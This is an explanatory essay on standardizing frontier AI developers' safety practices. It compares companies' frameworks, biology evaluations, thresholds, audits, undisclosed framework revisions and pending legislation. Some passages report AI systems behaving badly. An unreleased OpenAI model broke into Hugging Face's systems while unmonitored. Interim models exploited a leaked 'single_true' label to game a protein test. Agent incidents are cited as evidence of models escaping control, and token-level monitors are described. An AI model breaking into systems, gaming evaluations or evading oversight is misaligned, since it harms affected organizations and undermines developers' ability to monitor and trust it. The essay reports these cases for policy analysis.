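# When to standardize AI developers' safety practices and when to let them differ

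## Safety processes at AI developers and what standardizing them means

A small number of companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each of these developers has its own safety processes, which are its routines for finding, reducing and reporting the risks of its models. Many also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will test for severe risks and respond to them. Governments, standards bodies and the developers are now writing common rules for safety processes. A standard, in the broad sense, is a specification that several developers follow, whether by choice, by contract or by law. People disagree about which parts of a safety process should become common and how much evidence to wait for first.

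System cards are the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models. Two from the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), address whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the two companies approached the question differently.

Anthropic relied heavily on specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defense, who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. OpenAI also used expert testers, but it built its assessment around four sets of questions on laboratory troubleshooting because it hypothesized that novices mostly lack hands-on skill. Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three of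 the four sets.

Even when the companies used the same test, they set different thresholds. Both ran a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, on which expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. Anthropic set its threshold at that average, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. Both models scored above 55%, so the difference didn't matter in September, but a model scoring 25% would have exceeded Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

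Both also ran a test from Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble properly. In its main version of the test, Anthropic supplied no labelled examples and required only that the model beat a standard protein-prediction program, which it did. OpenAI supplied 5,000 labelled examples, scored the answers on a different scale and set a threshold of 0.600, which Astra missed with a score of 0.528. These two results don't show which model is better at the task.

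The companies nonetheless reached the same conclusions. Each decided to treat its model as able to help a novice toward a known weapon, but as falling below the company's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

If an official required both companies to use one test, outsiders could compare the models, and neither developer could choose an easier test. But the official would have to choose between expert panels and question sets, and nobody has established which better measures real danger. Both approaches have known weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, accepts Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it may rest on fewer than ten experts, with no independent check. OpenAI suspects that two of its four question sets are saturated, meaning models now score too high for the test to tell them apart, and may retire both.

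### Five layers of a safety process

The official need not take or leave a safety process whole. It has at least five layers.

Reporting is what a developer discloses about its tests, and to whom. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for how a model report should present chemical and biological tests. On the virology questions, OpenAI's own run gave Astra 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counted as correct. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version and excluded refusals, got 57.8%. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how refusals were counted, which is why a reporting standard is useful. Outsiders can apply such a standard even to developers who never adopted it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports with the STREAM criteria, although developers wrote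 the reports before the criteria existed. Because details of a weapons test may help an attacker, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposes three tiers of disclosure.

Measurement is the test itself, including the tasks, the tools and time the model gets, the human baseline and the scoring rule. The Frontier Model Forum describes the science of these tests as at an early stage and says the tests vary widely in purpose and method. In an uplift trial, which uses no question set, one group attempts a task with the model's help and a control group attempts it with only ordinary internet resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a controlled trial of this kind for one of seven developers.

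A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one if it can substitute for the scarce specialists needed for a novel weapon. OpenAI has two similar thresholds. Developers may be converging on thresholds without being required to, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold.

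A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection of the model's files against theft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards against biological misuse. The research organization GovAI says in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It recommends that developers report performance on shared benchmarks, including how often a filter blocks harmless requests.

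Internal governance determines who in the company makes decisions, what evidence they base them on, and who can stop a release. Before using Astra models more widely as internal coding agents, OpenAI required them to pass an evaluation of whether they behave as intended. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet its new security rules.

Safety processes can also be divided in other ways. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine, and the first, "responsible capability scaling", combines thresholds, safeguards and internal accountability.

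A rule-maker can standardize any one of these layers without standardizing the others. Anthropic and OpenAI already use the same set of virology questions, but not the same threshold score. They could also adopt one report format while running different tests, or submit their release decisions to the same kind of audit while using different filters. But the layers depend on one another to some extent. If developers share a threshold but not a way to measure it, each judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The UK government wanted thresholds tied to observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on them. It also doubted that anyone could yet define a set of observations that would reliably detect every risk.

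### The forms a standard can take

Standards differ in force and in how quickly anyone can change them. Safety frameworks began as a habit, the weakest kind of standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, dates the first voluntary frameworks to September 2023. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, which turned the habit into an industry agreement. A company that breaks this promise damages its reputation but perhaps suffers little else, and the signatories can revise the terms as soon as they agree to. By September 2026 the practice had also entered law, and Anthropic kept a separate compliance framework for meeting its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

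Companies can reverse safety practices they adopted voluntarily. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch because the filter was stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This freedom let the company correct an error quickly, but it would also let a company drop a safeguard for worse reasons.

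Formal standards take much longer to develop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission define a standard narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 specialists for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and put the time to write an ISO standard at 18 to 36 months. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5. ISO has faster procedures, but they involve less scrutiny and leave more room for corporate influence.

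Companies adopt formal standards voluntarily, and the interviewees had seen little adoption in AI so far. Standards gain force when a law refers to them. In the European Union, standards from the official European bodies will create a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, so companies can use the fact that they follow these standards as evidence of compliance.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should keep to well-established, "trailing-edge" matters such as management procedures, while more agile groups write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters such as new test methods. Their case study was fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as techniques, so the conclusion may not fully apply to weapons testing, though the argument about speed probably does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety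 Frameworks and Standards* (2025) likewise finds that existing formal standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly to keep up with the technology.

Government documents range from voluntary advice to binding law. The UK government made everything on its 2023 list optional and warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable. A code of practice can go further by giving companies a recognized way to meet a legal duty. A statute binds every company within its scope, and only a legislature can change it, though legislators can leave the details to a document that officials can revise more easily.

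Even practices with little formal force can be hard to change. Lock-in occurs when a practice persists because switching is difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. Tests are prone to lock-in because scores from a new version are not directly comparable with earlier ones. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic regards the shifts as too small to matter, but a regulator whose rule depended on the exact score would have had to take them into account.

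### Minimums, methods and outcomes

A minimum standard sets the least a developer must do and lets it do more, while a uniform method requires every developer to follow the same procedure and allows no substitutes. If the official told both companies to run the virology questions and publish the scores, alongside any other tests they liked, that would be a minimum. If the score were the only basis for deciding on safeguards, that would be a uniform method, and the findings of Anthropic's expert panels could not affect the decision. Those panels found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had original ideas and that its plans were overoptimistic until someone challenged them. Anthropic based its conclusion largely on such findings, which a multiple-choice score would not have revealed. Many objections to standards are objections to uniform methods, and they apply to a minimum only when meeting it takes staff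 and money that would have gone into something better.

Standards also differ in whether they specify an outcome or a method. An outcome-based standard might require that people using the model get no closer to a working weapon than people using a search engine. A method-based standard might require a developer to test its model on SecureBio's questions and add safeguards once the model scores 31%. The outcome-based standard lets developers adopt better methods, but somebody has to be able to check the outcome.

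It is very hard to measure whether a safety practice reduces the risk from biological weapons, because catastrophes are too rare to count. In fields where harm is more frequent, evaluators can separate process measures, which record whether someone carried out a step, from outcome measures, which record whether harm fell. For weapons risk, evaluators have only proxies, and some are poor. Anthropic intends to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

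### Premature standardization and productive variation

Premature standardization means making a practice uniform before there is enough evidence that it beats the alternatives. A test can be well worth running but still too untried to require of every developer. A standard set early is not necessarily premature. Where most of the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing, as with a rule for counting refusals, a rough early choice does little damage. Choosing between expert panels and question sets is riskier, because one may be much worse at detecting danger. The amount of evidence needed also depends on how hard the choice would be to reverse.

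A test that OpenAI has retired shows the risk of requiring every developer to use the same one. The model received five candidate proteins and had to identify any that would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. OpenAI later found from transcripts that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". If a rule had required every developer to use this test, all of them would have relied on results open to the same leak. That would have been a common-cause failure, in which one shared flaw disables several systems at once, though more testers might also have found the leak sooner. OpenAI could also drop the test on its own, but a developer bound by a rule would have had to wait for the rule to change.

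Productive variation means differences between organizations that someone records and compares, so that others can learn from them. If two developers use different filters and neither tracks how often its filter fails, no one can learn from the difference, and it doesn't support the case for variety. The virus-shell tests don't qualify either. Both companies published results, but the results can't be compared because the inputs, tools and scoring all differed. Each company could fix this by running the other's version once. That would show which model is better at predicting virus shells, but not which version of the test is a better measure of danger.

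### Three positions and five questions

Some people want common standards now. They argue that a shared minimum would raise safety practices at the weakest developer, whose failures could harm everyone. Others would let methods differ until there is evidence about which work best, because a uniform rule would prevent the comparisons that could provide it. A third group wants common reports and measurements now, with each developer free to choose its own methods.

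These positions depend on different answers to five factual questions, and much of the evidence comes from medicine, industry and formal models of learning. One question is whether variation helps a group find better methods or mostly divides its effort among too many of them. Another is whether anyone can identify the good performers. An approach called positive deviance requires this, since investigators find the members of a group with unusually good results, work out what they do differently and spread it. Good performers are harder to identify when the harm is rare, because a clean record may be luck.

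It also matters whether organized sharing works. In an improvement collaborative, teams from several organizations work on one problem, test changes and share results on a schedule. Evaluators of these programs have to rule out a secular trend, which is an improvement that was happening everywhere anyway. Another question is how quickly safety practices diffuse, or spread from one organization to others. If good practices diffuse quickly unaided, a requirement adds little, but if they stall, waiting leaves the slowest developers where they are. The last question is how much early standards have locked organizations into poor methods, and how much harm has occurred while waiting for late ones.

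## How much developers' safety practices differ today

People who want common standards and people who want methods to differ both assume that the leading AI developers now work in different ways. Nearly all of these developers' safety frameworks commit the company to testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting the model and making someone accountable. The frameworks differ on the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, when to test for it, and what the company has committed to do once it finds it.

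### The versions in force

Developers rewrite their safety frameworks often, so any comparison needs dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fifth version since February. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, dates Google DeepMind's current version to April 17, 2026, Meta's to April 7 and xAI's to June 30.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the five, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two events led to the safety changes OpenAI announced that day. OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI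 models. The 2025 framework still applied when OpenAI released Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two thresholds.

Some companies now have both a general safety policy and a separate document on legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, and Anthropic has a compliance framework. A company's two documents can cover different risks. Anthropic's compliance framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it, so someone who compared only the better-known safety policies would miss those tiers.

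### What the frameworks share

METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and checked each for nine elements. All twelve included safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. Eleven included measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and nine gave some timetable for testing. Eight gave conditions for halting development itself.

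The rarest element was a promise to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, which seven companies made. This matters because a dangerous model can look safe if testers give it poor tools or careless instructions.

Six frameworks had all nine elements on METR's checklist, including those of four of the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta). The framework of the fifth, xAI, lacked three important elements: conditions for halting development, a testing timetable and a promise to test for models' full abilities.

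Developers' frameworks varied more in which risks they covered. The most common were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

Six of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison, and some of the shared elements have changed in substance. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to pause training if a model required stronger security than the company had in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026, and Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances. In April, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", though it still requires strong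 evidence that the mitigations work. Both frameworks could still meet a checklist item on conditions for stopping, but their commitments to stop are now much weaker.

### One risk, three definitions

Biological weapons are a good test of how similar developers' safety practices are, since developers have worked on this risk for years and their thresholds were already thought to be converging. The table gives three developers' definitions. Anthropic's come from its current policy and the others from METR's excerpts. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since METR quoted it.

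| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower threshold** | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices to create a known biological or chemical threat | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale; also covers radiological and nuclear weapons |
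| **Higher threshold** | A well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists | An expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model could produce a regulated or novel agent with no human intervention | None |
| **Baseline for comparison** | AI models of 2023 (higher threshold only) | Tools available in 2021 (lower threshold only) | No generative AI |
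| **Main evidence** | Expert panels' ratings of the model's help | Question sets on laboratory troubleshooting, with expert testers | Effect on attackers in reference scenarios |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar, but OpenAI's covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. Both depend on the attacker's skill, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on the attacker's resources, so a rich amateur would fall under one kind of threshold and a poor virologist under the other.

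Differences in how the developers word their higher thresholds could change which safeguards a model needs. A model that could run an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI would have to apply safeguards during development as well as before release. The same model would reach only Anthropic's lower threshold, because the higher one requires a novel weapon, so Anthropic's existing protections would be enough.

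All three companies use a fixed point in the past as their baseline, so a model can still cross a threshold even if rival models already give the same help. But less help counts as new when the baseline is later. For example, something a chatbot could already explain in 2023 counts toward OpenAI's lower threshold but would not count toward Anthropic's higher one.

Developers differ in how precisely they define their thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic treats its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It defines doubling as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. If a company's effective scale, which combines computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year,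 doubled progress would mean growth of about 81-fold.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold of AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a 40% speed-up meets this threshold. A 40% speed-up clearly falls short of Anthropic's definition, though assessors could still disagree about what caused a larger one.

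### When companies test and what they do next

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Until February 2026, it required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning. Naver, a South Korean developer, had a similar rule that required tests every quarter or after a sixfold rise in performance, but dropped it this year.

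The companies also differ in how firmly they commit to acting on test results. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, the lower of its thresholds. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's restraint can't contain a risk that depends on all of them. For novel biological weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Meeting it would probably require security near level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation if other companies don't.

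Three of the five frameworks make a company's conduct depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. Anthropic promises to delay development, where necessary, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model as capable as its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Doing so also complicates the argument that the industry can learn from differences in practice. If one company may loosen its safeguards because another has lapsed, the two are no longer testing different methods independently.

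### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Google DeepMind's framework once named three councils with a role in such decisions, but since version 3.0 it has referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

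Outside checks also differ. Anthropic sends reviewers a nearly complete private version of its risk report and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it is working toward doing this regularly, but it requires itself to do so in only two cases: when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk, or when the trust requests a review.

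OpenAI has started to bring assessors inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These four organizations evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Anthropic's reviewers can challenge the reasoning in a report, while embedded assessors may notice things the company didn't think to write down. The OpenAI program is too new for anyone to know which arrangement finds more faults.

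### How far the companies are from the best of their peers

Stelling and colleagues, then working at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure the differences by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and grouped them into finding risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

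Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice already used by at least one company on each criterion. That is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic.

Companies could gain more from copying each other's best practices in governance than in risk analysis. The combined best practices would score 75% in governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis, where the median is 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while methods of analyzing AI risk may still need to be developed. For example, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A rule requiring all companies to copy the best existing practices would therefore improve governance more than it would help with the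 hardest technical problems.

These percentages measure how much of an ideal framework, as defined by the researchers, each company has put in writing. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring took some subjective judgment. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean a company is twice as safe as one at 17%. No one has shown that the practices behind the 54% would work well together or that they reduce harm. The scores also predate the framework versions that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

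### Changes without notice

Comparing developers' practices over time requires knowing when each company changed its own. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. He then traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, producing 710 entries.

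A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or the consequences of a test result. Rewording alone didn't count. For each material change, the question was whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

For eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published some explanation of the revision. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The explanations did not mention 30% of the changes at all. That share rises to 64% when it includes changes mentioned only vaguely, as when a company names the general area of a change but not its direction. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI had published no explanation for them.

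Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. The companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so the frameworks as a whole aren't necessarily getting weaker.

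Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. But they left similar shares entirely unmentioned, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The companies seem to describe weakenings more vaguely, rather than omit them more often.

The broad finding is probably sound, but the exact rates are less certain. Language models did the first round of coding and checked it, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules. Two models that recoded a sample often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, although the overall rates moved by a few points.

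Anthropic has used both a fixed schedule and a set growth in computing power to decide when to test for dangers, so its record should help an evaluator compare how many dangers each rule catches. But when Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it described the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the computing trigger. An evaluator who relied on the announcement could think that both rules applied in 2026, and credit the old trigger with problems that the schedule had caught.

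Comparisons between companies can also go out of date. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped the number, and the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. An evaluator using the older text would conclude that Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured this risk in nearly the same way.

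In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its safety framework with one that had a narrower scope but the same version number. The first file covered models that matched the most advanced existing ones, while the second covered only models that exceeded them. Two researchers could therefore both cite version 1.1 accurately and disagree about which models it covered.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, solves much of this. Anthropic has published five redlines, but none for version 3.0, its largest recent revision. Zhu checked one in detail and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Readers of the redline still have to work out which edits matter.

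Zhu proposes requiring AI developers to list every material change to their safety frameworks and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. Existing law doesn't require such a list. California requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The European code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Under either, a company can explain its changes in general terms.

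### Promises and practice

This evidence comes mainly from documents, and practice can change a great deal while a document stays the same. OpenAI's framework didn't change between April 2025 and August 2026. During that time, one of its models broke into Hugging Face while running without monitoring, which OpenAI's chief scientist said was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company then built monitors that check every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitors add about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI made them compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its more capable models. This was one of the largest changes in safety practice that year, and a comparison of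 frameworks would have missed it.

Companies' practices can also be more similar than their documents suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI define biological risk differently but reached the same conclusions about their September models.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a company has kept a promise. In its policy, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its original ones, and in the summer it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter. A filter that blocks much less may be just as hard for an attacker to get around, but the policy gives no measure for checking this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the safeguards worked.

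## The case for common standards now

People who want common standards now argue that competing developers are badly placed to find the best way to make AI safe, because much of the danger falls on strangers when a company cuts corners. They don't claim that anyone has found the best way yet. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," says Representative Sara Jacobs (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for binding standards written by the government, with mandatory independent audits. In their letter, the groups welcome the companies' recent promises of openness but point out that the companies themselves decide how much to disclose.

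In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) points to the decade in which Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, which he considers a failure. He wants a law on AI because only a law can bind every company, including those that would never comply voluntarily.

### Competition and who bears the harm

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and prevents $40 million of expected harm, of which $3 million would have fallen on the developer itself. Society as a whole gains $30 million, but the developer loses $7 million. A developer that buys the precaution anyway has less to spend on its next model than a rival that doesn't. A rule requiring every developer to buy it would remove that disadvantage, though each would still have to pay for it.

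Precautions do cost this kind of money. OpenAI's new monitors, for example, noticeably raise its computing costs. Three of the leading developers' frameworks already let rivals' behavior influence the company's own. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Executives who would like a slower race but expect to lose by leaving it are in the position the argument describes. But an executive who only wanted credit for caution could easily make the same statements.

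Competition doesn't drive safety spending to zero. OpenAI built its monitors after the Hugging Face breach had embarrassed it, though no law required them. The pressure to skimp on safety is probably worst where the victims would be strangers to the company, or where the harm is so rare that each company expects to escape it, and both are true of harm from biological weapons.

The arithmetic also depends on the precaution working. If it prevents $5 million of harm instead of $40 million, the rule makes every developer waste money. Competition is a good reason to require an effective precaution, but it doesn't help a rule-maker choose one, so people who want standards now need to show that effective precautions already exist.

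### Precautions that go unused

More than a hundred scientists, officials and company researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt those methods. Their conclusions carry some weight because some participants work for AI developers. They are still expert judgments, though, and "many" could mean a third of the incidents or nearly all.

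The participants also thought some areas were much readier for standards than others. For sexual abuse imagery, they considered the science comparatively mature and saw standardization and adoption as the main obstacles to using detection tools. For biological weapons, they were still asking for practical thresholds and studies of how much a model helps an attacker. Some practices for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, already had shared tools, but practices for many agents working together were still being researched. A rule-maker following this view would standardize some safeguards soon and be slower to standardize the biology tests, which Anthropic and OpenAI run very differently.

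AI developers sometimes leave precautions unused. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI was running the model without monitoring. Written policies also leave out precautions, and even the top company in Stelling and colleagues' scoring fell well short of its peers' combined best practices.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, complains more broadly that existing safety frameworks fall short of what mature industries do. Stelling and colleagues' results support this, particularly the low scores for defining how much risk a company would accept. But the comparison with mature industries shows the gap more clearly than it shows how to close it. Aircraft designers aim to keep any failure that would destroy the plane to about one in a billion flight hours, and they can check their designs against that target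 because they know how often parts fail. If a regulator set the same target for an AI developer, nobody could currently tell whether the developer had met it.

### Standards that slip

A company may also abandon its precautions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way NASA and its contractors came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals. Each flight that returned safely made the damage seem more normal, until *Challenger* was lost in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies the phrase to AI companies, whose standards can slip in the same way under pressure.

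Most of the material changes that Zhu traced in the safety frameworks' existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers may be drifting from their commitments, or they may have learned that the early ones were badly designed. Anthropic probably loosened its biology filter because of what it had learned, and an outside standard would have delayed that change.

If companies had to justify each loosening of a safety practice to someone who could refuse it, it would be easier to tell whether they had learned something or let their standards drift. This is probably the best argument for an outside standard-setter, and it holds even if the standard-setter knows no more about AI than the company does.

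### What an auditor checks

Nearly everyone in the debate now favors outside auditors, who need a written document to audit against. If that document is the company's own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to test for four dangers and skips one, while another promises to test for a single danger and does. The first fails and the second passes, although the first tested for three times as many dangers.

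In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside evaluation but doubts that it can change companies' behavior on its own. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems evaluators find, and clear responsibility for fixing them. Without these, she warns, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

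A common standard helps only if its contents are sound. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends a bill that would license private companies to verify developers' safety. The reason it gives for not having the government run the tests itself is that "the tests don't exist yet." That view is compatible with common rules on who may audit, what auditors may see and what happens when a developer fails, but it makes requiring every auditor to use the same biology test harder to justify.

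### No second chance

Most industries learned safety partly from their accidents. ARI's coalition thinks this would be reckless for AI, which it says poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". If one error could kill millions of people, developers can't compare safety methods by waiting for one to fail.

The letter cites whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents. Both are good evidence that models can escape their developers' control. They are weaker evidence about extinction, which would also require a model to do far more damage after escaping. The incidents were also survivable, so developers could learn from them, as OpenAI did from its own.

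If catastrophes are too rare to show which developer's method is best, they are also too rare to show whether the official method works. The stakes justify acting before the evidence is complete, but they don't make the chosen method more likely to work. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the same bill as Jacobs, asks Congress to move "swiftly" and to "get it right", but it may not be able to do both in this field.

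### Who is writing the rules

By December 2026, companies and governments had several common rules in force or in preparation. They differ in which layers they cover and who could change them. The last column is partly inference because some of these bodies and laws don't exist yet.

| | **Main layers** | **How it could change** |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI** (planned) | Measurement, incident reporting, certification of auditors | By agreement among the companies that run it |
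| **White House accord** (in effect, voluntary) | Internal governance, with safeguards left to each company | By agreement between the White House and the signatories |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | All five | Officials could revise the standards; Congress would have to change their powers |
| **MONITOR Act** (introduced) | Measurement and release decisions | Officials could revise the tests; Congress would have to end the licensing |
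| **FRONTIER Act** (revised bill) | Reporting and outside verification | Officials could revise the criteria for verifiers; developers could revise their frameworks |
| **EU code of practice** (in effect) | Reporting and internal governance, with broad duties on measurement and safeguards | The European Commission could update it without amending the AI Act |

The planned authority grew out of an essay that Hassabis published in July. He called for the United States to create an organization that would test the most powerful models before release, using methods that were "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He wrote that industry would probably provide most of the money, because the organization would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. His proposal was mainly about measurement, and he wanted the tests to change as models did.

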